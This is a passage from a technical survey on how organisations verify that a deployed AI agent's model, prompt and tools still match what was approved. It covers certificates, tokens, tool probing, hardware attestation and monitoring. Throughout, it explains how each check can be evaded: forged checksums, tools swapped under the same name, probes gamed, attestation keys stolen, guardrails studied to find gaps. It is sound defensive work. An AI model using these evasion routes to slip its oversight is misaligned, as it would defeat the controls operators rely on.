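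The draft is also inconsistent about the text to hash. Its rules call for a standard way of writing JSON, a common text format for data, with a field called "prompt_template", but its sample code writes JSON differently and calls the field "prompt". Any difference in the text changes the hash, so two developers following different parts of the draft would get different checksums for the same agent. An unchanged agent would then be unable to get a token.

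### From checksum to token

Agentic JWT uses a client library, ordinary software that runs in the same process as the agent. The steps are:

1. An administrator or a deployment script registers the agent's configuration and public key with the authorisation server, which computes the checksum and stores it.
2. When the agent needs to call a service, the client library computes the checksum of its current configuration.
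3. The library sends the checksum to the authorisation server, along with the agent's identifier, the permissions it wants, the service it wants to reach and a credential for the application as a whole.
4. The server compares the checksum with the latest one registered for that agent. If they differ, it refuses the request and should log the mismatch.
5. If they match, the server issues a token that typically lasts five minutes. It contains the granted permissions, the checksum and the agent's public key.
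6. The agent presents the token to the service, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions. The service can also ask for proof of possession.

If the coding agent gained a browser, the library would compute a new checksum and the server would refuse the next token. A token issued just before the change would work for up to five more minutes.

Each agent has its own key, even when several run in one process, so an agent that reads another's token from shared memory can't use it at a service that requires proof of possession. The draft recommends this check but does not require it, and a service that skips it will accept the token from anyone.

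An organisation can also register a workflow, a fixed order of steps, some of which need a person's approval. The server then refuses a token for a step if an earlier required step is incomplete. But the client library reports which steps are complete, so this protection depends on the same software as the checksum.

The server compares each request with the latest registration only. If a company runs 50 copies of an agent and registers an update before installing it everywhere, the copies still on the old version can't get new tokens. The draft allows scripts to register changes automatically. If a script registers every new configuration without a review, the checksum records a newly added tool, such as a browser, but does not stop the agent from using it.

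### Can the server trust the checksum?

When the server issues a token, it receives a checksum from the client library instead of the agent's configuration. The checksum is not secret, since it appears in every token the agent presents to a service. Altered software could add the browser and keep sending the old checksum, and the server would find a match.

Goswami addresses this in two ways. In the first, the client library sends a hash of itself with each request, and the server compares it with the hash of the official release. A modified library can also send the official hash, so this check mainly catches accidental changes and careless attackers. The second is optional hardware attestation, where the evidence comes from outside the library.

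The timing of the checksum also matters. The 2025 paper describes computing checksums when the program starts and looking up the right one when an agent needs a token, so a browser added after start-up would not affect the checksum. In the 2026 draft, the library computes the checksum from the current configuration before each request, so the checksum would cover the browser. An organisation that adopts the design should confirm that its library recomputes the checksum before each request.

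Another limit is that many system prompts are templates with blanks for details such as a customer's name or the result of an earlier step, and the checksum covers only the template. An attacker who controls the text that fills a blank can insert instructions. Goswami acknowledges that such text is hard to tell apart from a legitimate value and proposes rules for what may fill each blank, but has not yet tested them widely.

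### The Agentic JWT proof of concept

Goswami built a system of four agents that finds and fixes known security flaws in software projects. A supervisor directs the others, a planner and a classifier work out which packages need updates, and a patcher changes the code. Only the patcher needs permission to write to the code repository. If all four agents shared one OAuth credential, the other three would have that permission too.

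Goswami tested twelve threats against this system, first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with Agentic JWT. They included stolen tokens, agents that posed as other agents, and a replaced client library. Goswami reports that the attacks worked with the OAuth tokens and that Agentic JWT blocked them. A proxy stood in for services such as GitHub, which do not support the new tokens.

The paper does not report the number of attempts or the results for individual threats, and defers the full results to a later publication, so it is unclear how the system detected a replaced library, the hardest case for this design. The 2026 draft adds one measurement, that issuing a token took about 4.3% longer than with standard OAuth. The proof of concept shows that the system is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence of security than Zhou's tests, which at least list each attack and how the software detected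 it.

### Approving the tool server

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts from the other end of the connection. Metere works at Enclawed, which makes agent software, and wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. An ordinary MCP connection would have offered the model every tool on those servers, including any that delete messages.

Under this design, the operator of a tool server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, the key that signed the document, and a clearance, meaning the most sensitive kind of data the server may handle. It can also list the web hosts where it is valid, but it does not list the server's tools.

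The host, which is the software that runs the agent, reads this document before it connects. It accepts the server only if all of the following hold:

- The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
- The signing key is on the host's own list of trusted keys and has not expired.
- The host allows that key to vouch for the stated clearance.
- The signature is valid.
- The clearance is high enough for the data involved.
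- The server's web host is on the document's list, if it has one.

The host also keeps its own list of the tools the agent may call on each server. It refuses a call to any other tool before sending anything over the network, even if the server offers it. In Enclawed's stricter edition, a failed server check blocks the connection, while in the open edition it produces a warning and leaves the decision to the host.

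If the coding agent's browser came from an MCP server that nobody had added to the host's list, the host would refuse to call it. But the list contains only tool names, so the host would still allow an approved tool if its supplier changed the code, description or inputs and kept the name.

### Tests of the server check

Metere tested the host with 31 tool names designed to slip past the list, such as an approved name followed by a second command or spelled with look-alike letters. The host refused all of them and sent nothing over the network. It also rejected twelve invalid server documents and accepted two valid ones. Writing these tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document that an attacker had copied to a different web host. The check on web hosts fixes this flaw.

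In a larger test, the language model Llama 3.2 generated 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused every one. This result was nearly certain in advance because the host accepts only exact matches and the model had no trusted key to sign documents with. The test is useful as a search for programming errors, but more attempts would add little evidence about the design.

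Metere also tested the system against Google's live Gmail server. The host forwarded a call to an approved tool and refused a call to one that was not on its list. Google does not publish the signed document, so Enclawed used its own signed connector, which contains Google's address and the approved tool names. In the case that motivated the design, the host therefore relied on the list of names, without a signed document from the server.

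### Leaving tool changes to a monitor

Metere states that the server check applies at the moment of connection. A server could pass it and later turn a read-only tool into one that changes data, or add an input that asks for personal details, while its identity remained genuine. The design leaves such changes to a separate monitor and omits any record of earlier tool definitions from the signed document to keep the format simple.

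The monitor would store each tool's definition the first time it sees the tool after connecting, under the server's verified identity and the tool's name, and compare later definitions with that copy. Without a verified identity, an impostor server could supply the original copy.

A monitor on the agent's own connection would probably have caught the Deadbugz server. The server check alone would have missed it if the operator had a trusted signature, because the server's identity did not change. But the monitor would miss a change made between a person's review and the agent's first connection, because it would treat the new version as normal.

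A server's signed document also has no expiry date of its own, so it remains valid until the signing key expires or the host stops trusting that key. Metere lists cancelling individual documents as future work.

### The three designs compared

The last three rows assume that the software reports the agent's tools accurately and that every call passes through the host's check.

| | Capability-bound certificate | Agentic JWT | Attested Tool-Server Admission |
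|---|---|---|---|
| What the hash or signature covers | Tool names, versions, code hashes and permissions; the certificate also names the model | System prompt, tool names, inputs and descriptions, and settings; tool code is optional | The server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, but no tools |
| Who supplies the current information | The agent, a library or a proxy, depending on the version | The client library in the agent's process | The server publishes its document, and the host sees each tool call |
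| Who checks it | The verifier that grants access | The authorisation server | The host that runs the agent |
| When | At each request for access | At each request for a token | Before connecting and before each tool call |
| The agent gains a browser | Refuses access | Refuses a new token | Refuses calls to the browser |
| A tool's code changes but its name, version and description do not | Refuses access if the hash covers the code | Issues a token, unless the tool has a deep checksum | Allows the call |
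| The agent loses a tool | Refuses access | Refuses a new token | Allows calls to the remaining tools |

The designs also protect different parties. A certificate or a token gives an outside service, such as another company's payment system, some evidence about the agent's tools. Attested Tool-Server Admission gives the outside service no such evidence, because the host checks tools for its own operator and issues no credential to the agent. However, the host doesn't need the agent to report its tools, since it examines each call as it happens.

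An organisation could combine the two approaches by storing a hash of each tool's approved definition beside its name on the host's list. The host would then also refuse a tool with a reworded description or a new input.

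## What should the record cover, and what changes escape it?

An enrolment record should cover the model, the system prompt, the definition and permissions of every tool, and the code of any tool that could do serious damage. A record that covers more lets fewer changes go unnoticed, but it can also force a new approval after more updates, so designs differ in how much they cover. Even the strictest record misses changes on a supplier's own servers, and it does little to limit an agent that has a general-purpose tool such as a command shell.

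### What each design leaves out

Zhou's certificate covers the model and tools but not the conversation, so an agent can build up memories and learn its users' preferences without a new certificate. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt. If a developer deletes the sentence "ask a person before changing the main branch" from the coding agent's prompt, the agent's tools and their hash stay the same. This fits Zhou's distinction, because the prompt influences which actions the agent chooses but not which are possible. But whoever approved the agent may have relied on that sentence.

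Agentic JWT would catch the deletion, because its checksum includes the system prompt, but harmless differences can also cause a mismatch. Goswami says the most common cause is that the client and the server clean up the prompt differently, yet classes every mismatch as a critical security error that may point to tampering or impersonation. If most alarms come from differences in line breaks, staff may start re-registering agents without checking what changed.

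*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026), a design for robots, takes the opposite approach and leaves the hash unchanged for most updates. It starts from canary deployment, in which an operator gives a new software version a small share of the work and watches for problems before switching over. Each new version normally has a new cryptographic identity, so if a robot's safety certificate names a particular identity, every update could require a new certification.

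ICAN-Deploy's identity hash covers the robot's standing instructions, two policy files, a persona profile that the operator assigns, the version of the runtime software, and the names of the robot's skills. The skills' version numbers are not in the hash. In the example that Qin and colleagues give, a robot has two skills, "grasp" and "place", both at version 1.0.0, and its operator wants to upgrade "grasp" to 1.1.0:

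1. The software checks that the new version is compatible with the robot's persona and contract, the rules for how the skill may behave.
2. It tries the new version in a shadow run, before the version takes on live work.
3. It makes version 1.1.0 provisionally active and watches its performance for a set period.
4. If the results are good enough, it makes 1.1.0 the active version. Otherwise it goes back to 1.0.0.

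The identity hash begins with 1a4bcc4f at every step. An audit log records the upgrade, but the robot's certificate stays valid and doesn't need to be reissued.

### The case for and against a stable identity

Qin and colleagues argue that changing the identity at each update would overwhelm the organisations that depend on it. With a million self-driving vehicles and one upgrade each per week, a million identity changes a week would have to reach the operator's certification database, the insurer and the regulator. They estimate that revalidation would take hours to days, during which the vehicle's status would be unclear. The numbers are illustrative, but the problem applies to any agent that other organisations certify. UPTANE, a system for updating car software, changes its signed records at each update, which Qin and colleagues consider acceptable because car components change less often.

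Qin and colleagues ran 100 upgrades on a simulated robot arm, and the hash never changed across 400 recorded steps. When they added version numbers to the hash, each of 100 upgrades produced three different hashes, one before, one during and one after the trial period. As they acknowledge, these results follow almost directly from the choice of what to hash, but the results do confirm that the software follows the design.

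A skill can change a great deal under the same name without changing ICAN-Deploy's identity hash. Qin and colleagues give the example of "grasp" at version 1.42.0, which applies force more aggressively than the original. The certificate would still be valid, although the certifier may have examined only the gentler version. Qin and colleagues leave such changes to the checks on persona and contract. The hash can therefore identify a robot over many years but cannot show that the robot still matches what was approved.

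The table applies the three rules to the coding agent and shows which changes would call for a new approval.

| Change | Zhou | Agentic JWT, default settings | ICAN-Deploy's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a browser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier releases a new version of unit_test with the same description and inputs | Yes | No | No |
| A developer edits the system prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
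| A developer replaces the model | Yes | Yes, if the settings name the model | No, unless one of the hashed files names it |
| A user sends a new message | No | No | No |

All three rules catch the browser. They differ mainly over updates to tools that the agent already has.

An organisation could keep a stable identity for the agent and attach a separate approval to each version, rather than use one hash for both. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a registry of published agents. Each agent has a manifest of its abilities, permissions and dependencies, the evidence about it is tied to a particular version, and an append-only log records whether it is active, deprecated or revoked. If a robot's record had this form, an upgrade to "grasp" would leave its identity unchanged, but the new version would start without the old one's evidence.

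### Who reviews 520 updates a year?

Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would need 520 new certificates a year. Signing them all would take about a twentieth of a second, but reviewing one agent's updates at 15 minutes each would take 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. Issuing one certificate a week for all ten tools would cut the signatures to 52, but someone would still have to read 520 updates. Sharing reviews helps more. If 20 agents use the same tools, one review of each new version could serve all of them, provided that the update doesn't add an ability that is dangerous in combination with an agent's other tools.

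The number of reviews also depends on what the record covers. Zhou's hash includes version numbers, so every release of a tool changes it, even one that only fixes a typo. The npm servers that Liu and colleagues studied averaged 18 releases each over at most about a year and a half, so ten such servers would produce at least about 120 releases a year. A record that covered only tool definitions would change less often, but it would miss changes to the code behind them.

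Zhou does not specify who should read the changes before reauthorising the agent, and Agentic JWT's automatic registration can let a change through without anyone reading it. Goswami's 2025 paper suggests requiring cryptographic proof that a registration came through the official process for installing new versions. That would stop an outsider from registering an altered agent, but it would not ensure that anyone had considered whether the agent should have its new tools.

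A workable compromise is to have a person review only some changes. Someone other than the developer would approve new tools, wider permissions and new destinations for data, while automatic tests could handle routine releases of low-risk tools. An update shouldn't skip review just because old calls still work, since Ameur and colleagues found such updates that also gave tools more reach. For the few tools that can spend money, delete data or run commands, the record should also cover the code, as Agentic JWT's optional "deep" checksum does.

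### When the code is out of reach

Many suppliers don't publish their tools' code. For these tools, Zhou's hash covers only the name, version and input format, so it misses any code change that leaves those three the same. Publishing the code doesn't fully solve this for a hosted tool, because the supplier may be running different code from what it published.

Zhou suggests catching such changes by rerunning the model on its stored input, the method that exposed false output in the attack tests. A rerun would probably miss a changed tool, because the stored input would already include the tool's altered answer, and the model would respond to it in the same way.

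### Comparing a tool's answers with old ones

ProbeID, a system Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the tool itself. When an organisation approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs, called probes, and stores the answers. It removes details that change on every call, such as timestamps. Later it sends a secret random selection of the same probes and measures how far the new answers differ from the stored ones, from 0 (identical) to 1.

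ProbeID accepts the tool if the average difference is no more than

*s* + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

where *s* is how much the tool's answers varied when the organisation approved it, *m* is the number of probes, and δ is the error rate that the operator will tolerate. For a tool that always gives the same answers, *s* is 0. With δ = 0.05, the limit is then about 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. With a single probe it is about 1.36, which no difference can exceed, so the tool passes whatever it answers.

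More probes let ProbeID detect smaller changes. Chen and colleagues altered tools to give wrong answers to one input in twenty, an average difference of about 0.05 if each wrong answer counts in full. This is below the detection limit even with 512 probes, and 14 of the 22 altered tools on the researchers' own machines passed. A stricter test, developed after they saw these results, refused every altered tool whose answers differed by more than its normal variation, but it also refused every legitimate update they tried that changed a tool's answers.

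ProbeID can also pick out an approved tool from imitations. When eight imitations copied the original's description, it chose the original in 95.6% of 450 cases, while software that relied on descriptions did no better than chance (about one in nine). Simpler comparisons of the tools' answers did equally well, so the benefit comes from examining the answers rather than from ProbeID's particular formula.

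### Tools that changed under fixed versions

To see how often ordinary tools change their answers, Chen and colleagues installed 16 public MCP servers at fixed versions and sent the same inputs to their 59 read-only tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

- Three weather tools gave new answers because the weather and forecasts had changed.
- A tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted steadily, from a difference of 0.10 after one day to 1.00, the maximum, by day 55. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the online service behind it but could not identify the cause.
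- Three tools, two of them for files, changed after a reinstallation. Their versions were the same, but they relied on another library whose version was not fixed, and their error messages came out differently.

These changes show that remote services and the libraries underneath a tool can change while its version number stays fixed. None of them suggests an attack. In the last group, a hash of the tool's own code would have stayed the same, so a code hash has to cover the underlying libraries too.

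Chen and colleagues then applied one of ProbeID's settings, with at most 32 probes per tool, to the last set of answers. It refused four of the 59 tools, including three of the seven that had changed. The other refusal was a false alarm caused by a timeout. Three of the four changed tools that it accepted had only one stored probe, and a single probe can never lead to a refusal.

### Swapped tools in a working agent

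The other main test gave an agent altered tools. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with copies that had the same tool descriptions but returned some wrong values, and also sent every call to the original servers to identify the wrong answers.

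| Check | Wrong answers the agent received | Tasks with at least one wrong answer | Calls refused | Probes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ProbeID's own measure, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Exact match, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

The number of tasks fell from 15 to 9 in all three repeats of the experiment. With the original servers, ProbeID refused nothing. The exact comparison, which uses fewer resources, did about as well because a wrong conversion often changed only one part of a longer answer. ProbeID's measure gives partial credit for the unchanged parts, so the differences were small and took more probes to detect. However, Chen and colleagues chose the lower-resource setting after seeing earlier results, so it could perform worse on new attacks.

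Two altered tools passed every time. One calculates the determinant, a number derived from a square table of numbers, for a table the agent has stored under a name. The probes used invented names, so both the original and the altered tool reported that no such table existed. The other tool converts several quantities at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the altered version got wrong. Repeating the same probes would not have exposed either change. Someone would have to write better ones, which for the determinant tool means storing a table before asking for its determinant.

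The benchmark rated all 16 tasks as successful with both the original and the altered tools, so its results did not reveal the change. An organisation that judges its agents by whether they finish their work could easily miss a swapped tool.

ProbeID also checks only a tool's answers, so the counterfeit email package that secretly copied outgoing messages would pass if its replies stayed the same. A supplier who learned the probes could make the tool answer them correctly and falsify its other answers. The stored answers must come from an honest version of the tool, and tools that change data need a test copy that can be reset after each check. A full check takes hundreds of calls, which Chen and colleagues say can last minutes on a slow remote tool. A legitimate update can also cause a refusal, so someone still has to review the update and record new answers, which adds to the work of re-enrolment.

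### Descriptions that were wrong from the start

A hash can also protect a description that was never accurate. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with their code. The researchers' software traced calls between functions, used a language model to summarise the code's behaviour and the documentation's claims, and measured how much of that behaviour the documentation covered.

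| Share of the code's behaviour that the documentation covers | Servers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Under 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues consider the mismatch substantial in the last two groups, which together make up 13.6% of the servers. The longport-mcp server offered access to a share-trading service, but its documentation did not mention the functions that place and cancel orders. The zerops-mcp server was described as having read-only access to GitHub but had a function that changes user information. The mcpx-py server was described as a general development kit but contained an undocumented function that can stop any program on the computer.

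Popularity is a weak safeguard. About a quarter of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars fell into the two lowest groups, though only two were in the very lowest. This may be because larger projects have more functions to document.

The 13.6% is a better guide to poor documentation than to danger. The software read files such as each project's introduction, which may differ from the descriptions the server sends to a model. Some undocumented functions may also be internal ones that no agent can call. Li and colleagues do not report checking by hand how often their software was wrong. They found no evidence that the developers of most of these servers meant to mislead anyone.

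An enrolment record can be wrong even if the tool never changes. If an organisation approves longport-mcp as a source of market data, its record is wrong from the first day, because the code already contains functions that place orders. The hashes of the description and the code will still match at every check. Only a reviewer who reads the code, or a limit on which functions the agent may call, would prevent an unexpected trade.

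### A shell in the record

A record that lists a general-purpose tool can be accurate and still set no useful limit. A shell, for example, runs any command that a person could type on the same computer. Suppose the coding agent's record lists a shell, its version, the hash of its code and permission to run commands on a developer's laptop. The agent can use the shell to download a browser, send source code to an outside address or read passwords from a settings file, all without changing its manifest hash.

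Zhou suggests that an organisation can either confine such tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, or leave them unconfined and monitor what the agent does. Zhou argues that monitoring takes a lot of computing because the only general way to confirm the result of an arbitrary program is to run it again. If the work takes *W* units of computing, the check takes at least *W* more, so at most half of the total goes to useful work. With *k* independent checkers, the share is at most 1/(*k* + 1).

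Zhou presents this as an informal observation and leaves a full proof to later work. The observation also addresses a narrower question than an organisation would ask about a shell. Running a command again can confirm that the agent reported its result correctly, but if the command uploaded the company's source code, the second run would only confirm the upload.

A sandbox limits what an agent can do without anyone having to predict or repeat its commands. If the shell runs on an isolated machine that holds only the project folder and has no network connection, the agent can't use it to send code to a stranger, whatever command it chooses. The record therefore has to describe the sandbox in detail, including the folders, network addresses and accounts the shell can reach. An agent with a confined shell and one with a shell on a developer's laptop may have the same tool name, version and code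 hash, and differ only in their permissions.

Even then, the software that builds the manifest has to read the sandbox's actual settings. If it copies the permissions from the original approval, the hash will still match after someone opens the sandbox to the internet.

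## How can a verifier know that the record describes the agent now running?

The strongest evidence comes from hardware. A processor can hash the software it loads and sign the result with a key the software cannot read. A verifier can then confirm that the approved orchestration layer is running, and so has reason to trust the manifest hash that layer computes. This evidence covers the code the machine loaded, but not the tools the agent gains later or a model on another company's servers. Since 2025, researchers have extracted signing keys from such processors. For a model behind an API, a verifier can rerun recorded requests and compare the answers. Matching answers limit how often a substitute model could behave differently, but they do not rule out a substitute.

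### The parties to an attestation

In their architecture for remote attestation, also known as RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among these roles:

| Role | Job | In the coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The machine that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the key that signs the evidence | The maker of the processor |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the measurements that an approved machine should produce | The team that built the approved orchestration layer |
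| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | The organisation's attestation service |
| Relying Party | Uses the result to decide whether to grant access | The company's code repository |

One organisation can fill several roles. *TEE Anchor* describes an extension of SPIRE in which the central server judges the evidence and issues a certificate that other services accept without seeing the evidence. Those services don't have to understand attestation, but they all depend on the central server.

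As Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, an agent's signed log of its actions cannot replace this evidence, because the software that writes the log may itself have changed.

A separate measuring component helps only if the verifier trusts everything that feeds it. For example, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, stores and signs measurements but doesn't collect them, so the verifier has to trust both the chip and the software that supplies the measurements.

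### From loading the code to granting access

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a region that the processor isolates so that even the operating system can't read or change what runs there. Suppose the organisation runs the coding agent's orchestration layer in a TEE. Attestation could then work like this:

1. The machine loads the orchestration layer into the enclave, and the hardware or its firmware hashes it. The result is the measurement, *m*.
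2. The software in the enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, *n*.
4. The software hashes its public key *pk* together with the random number, which gives *d* = SHA-256(*pk*, *n*), and passes *d* to the hardware.
5. The hardware puts *m* and *d* into a report and signs it with an attestation key that the software can't read.
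6. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads to the maker of the processor.
7. The verifier compares *m* with the expected measurement. It also computes *d* itself, from the number it sent and the public key that the agent used on this connection.
8. If everything matches, the verifier accepts the agent's key as belonging to the approved software.

The software supplies *d*, so altered software could put anything in it, but then its measurement *m* would not match the expected value. If *m* matches, the verifier knows which program computed *d* and can read that program's code to see how.

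The expected measurement is a hash, which is useful only if someone knows which source code it belongs to. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router that forwards agents' requests to model providers from inside an enclave. They published a build method that gives the same measurement to anyone who compiles the source, and kept the part that handles the requests to 851 lines so that people could review it. In a small test, one coding agent found eight of the ten flaws that the researchers had planted in the code, and another found all ten.

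The client in this design checks the measurement before sending any data. An organisation should likewise check an agent's measurement before issuing it a credential, rather than afterwards in an audit.

Sokolov tested the basic checks on a software imitation of a TPM. The verifier accepted a correct, fresh report and detected a change in the model's measurement. It rejected an old report sent in answer to a new random number, and it rejected a forged record of an agent's action attached to a genuine report. The test shows that the steps work together, but an imitation TPM provides no hardware protection, and the test used a short piece of data in place of a real model file.

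### Evidence for the current connection

The public key in step 4 prevents a relay attack, in which a changed agent forwards a report from an unchanged copy. RA-TLS is a widely used way to include the key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes how the enclave creates a new key pair each time it starts, puts the hash of the public key into the signed report, and then places the report inside an ordinary certificate.

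*PRA-TLS* explains how either side of a TLS connection can check the report in the other's certificate while they set up encryption. In a mutual TLS connection, the coding agent could present such a certificate to the code repository. The design needs no change to the TLS protocol, because certificates can already include extra fields.

A report that the enclave created at start-up doesn't contain a random number from the verifier now checking it. This matters little for code that the hardware hashed once at loading, but a tool list in the same report could be badly out of date.

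*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties evidence to a single connection. In the usual TLS 1.3 handshake, the server creates a temporary public value for each connection. The evidence contains a hash of this value, and the client compares this hash with one it computes from the value it received. The hashes differ if the evidence came from another connection. The system must also confirm that the value came from a live connection on the protected machine, or an attacker could obtain evidence for a value created elsewhere.

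Tying evidence to a connection doesn't show which of two identical enclaves is at the other end. *TEE Anchor* describes a "diversion" attack, in which someone steers a connection to a different machine that runs the same software, so the verifier receives genuine evidence from the wrong machine.

### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is safe, as Xie and colleagues stress. If the approved orchestration layer has a flaw that lets a web page take control of it, the attestation report will be valid before and after the attack, because the hardware hashed the program when it was loaded and the program file has not changed.

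The measurement *m* also stays the same when the coding agent gains its browser, so Zhou concludes that an agent in a TEE still needs a certificate that lists its tools.

One way to combine the measurement with the certificate is to add the manifest hash to the data that the software passes to the hardware:

*d* = SHA-256(*pk*, *n*, *H*(*t*))

Here *H*(*t*) is the hash of the tools in the live registry. The software would send *H*(*t*) to the verifier with the report. The verifier would check that *m* belongs to the approved orchestration layer, that *d* includes this *H*(*t*), and that *H*(*t*) equals the manifest hash in the agent's certificate. The approved code would still have to read the live registry.

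The model may be outside the enclave. If the agent calls a model through a provider's API, the report can cover the code that makes the call but not the model that answers. Sokolov notes that even when the model is on the organisation's own machines, someone has to arrange for the hardware to measure the model file, which many deployments don't do.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on the TEEs in current servers. Both require installing a small device between a machine's memory and its slot. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail device can be built from ordinary parts for less than $1,000, and its developers in some cases obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also used the keys to defeat the protections on Nvidia's graphics processors and run AI workloads outside any TEE.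 The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access to the machine, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

Both attacks work because current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, which lets someone who can watch or redirect memory traffic learn secrets. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix needs new hardware and that waiting for it is not realistic as of 2026. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

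Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan generation of server processors that extracted the root secret behind the chip's attestation key.

Someone who holds an attestation key can sign a report with any measurement. The report could then present an altered orchestration layer as the approved one and include the old two-tool manifest hash. The signature would be valid, and the verifier would have no way to detect the change.

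How much this matters depends on who has the machine. An organisation that runs its own agents in a large cloud provider's data centre relies mainly on that provider's physical security. A service that accepts agents from other companies has a harder problem, because an agent's owner may also be the attacker and may keep the machine in an office.

*TEE Anchor* offers a partial remedy. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. In tests, this check took about five milliseconds. An attacker who steals a key from their own machine can't pass it off as a key from the organisation's data centre, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to its chip. But the method relies on the organisation to keep attackers away from its own machines. It also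 doesn't prevent software attacks that never touch the hardware, though it lets the organisation revoke a compromised machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

Developers may not want to reveal their agents' instructions to verifiers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest only the part that users need to know about. In its example, a developer claims that an agent's answers pass through a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false content.

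The developer puts the guardrail into an open-source wrapper program and loads the wrapper into an enclave. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent. When a user sends a request, the guardrail checks the agent's work, and the wrapper obtains a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. The user compares the measurement with that of the published source and recomputes the hash from the text they sent and received.

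Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclave service. Verification failed in all ten trials where they changed the guardrail's code, and in all 200 where they changed the signed document or the answer. Answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than outside the enclave, and each signed document took about a tenth of a second to create. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine able to run the same agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold its entire system in memory.

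The main weakness for enrolment is that the hardware never measures the agent. A developer could give the agent a browser without changing the signed document. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave could also disable the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text instructions, not executable code, after the measurement.

The wrapper could be more useful for enrolment if it contained the approved tool list and rejected calls to any other tool. The measurement would then cover the limit on the agent's tools, and the agent itself could stay private. This requires every tool call to go through the wrapper.

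The guardrail can also be wrong. In the researchers' tests, a content filter caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study the open-source filter to find ways around it. The researchers therefore warn against presenting the proof as evidence that an agent is safe.

### Comparing the configuration without special hardware

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's model, tools and system prompt without a TEE. The organisation that owns the agent writes the approved configuration into the agent's identity token. Each request to another organisation comes with a signed report of the current configuration, which the receiving organisation compares with the approved one. This gives the receiver information that an ordinary certificate lacks.

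The experiments used a simpler version. Eight simulated organisations ran in one process, and ATI compared the agent's configuration with the approved one just before it called the model. Each attack ran 75 times, across five models and five wordings.

| Attack | Stopped before the configuration check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a harmful version | 81% | 100% |
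| Someone replaces the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, the model replacement always succeeded because the new model did the work and nothing in its behaviour revealed the change. The agents' models refused most of the harmful-tool attacks even without the check. The 19-point gain is no larger than some of the random variation Nguyen and Husain saw elsewhere in their results, but a score of exactly 100% is what a fixed comparison should produce.

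The comparison identifies a tool by its module and function names. If a supplier changed the code but kept both names, the tool would still pass, although Zhou's code hash would catch the change. The experiments pinned only one tool, a web search, and none of the 14 attacks added a new tool, so the results don't show whether ATI would refuse the coding agent after it gained a browser.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their check doesn't measure program files, containers or the underlying computer. In the simulation it produced no signed report, because the same process made the measurement and judged it. It ran once, when a request entered the system, and did not check other agents that the request reached later. Their released package uses signed reports, but the caller's own computer creates them, so ATI can't detect a false report from a compromised machine.

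ATI is therefore most useful against mistakes and against attackers who can change an agent's settings but not the software that reports them. A company that forgot to tell its partners about a new model would fail the check, but it could pass if it were deliberately hiding the model.

### Behaviour as evidence

A verifier can also use an agent's actions as evidence. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers, where an agent inherits its user's access to files and programs. AEGIS tests whether the agent stays within its assigned job, regardless of which code or model it runs.

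AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile tied to its job number in the supercomputer's scheduler. The profile sets out which files the agent may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may use, how much data it may send and how long it may run. A monitor in each machine's operating system records the agent's requests to open files, start programs and use the network. The monitor sends signed evidence to a central verifier at regular intervals, and the verifier also issues random challenges so that nobody can delay a report. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove access, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials.

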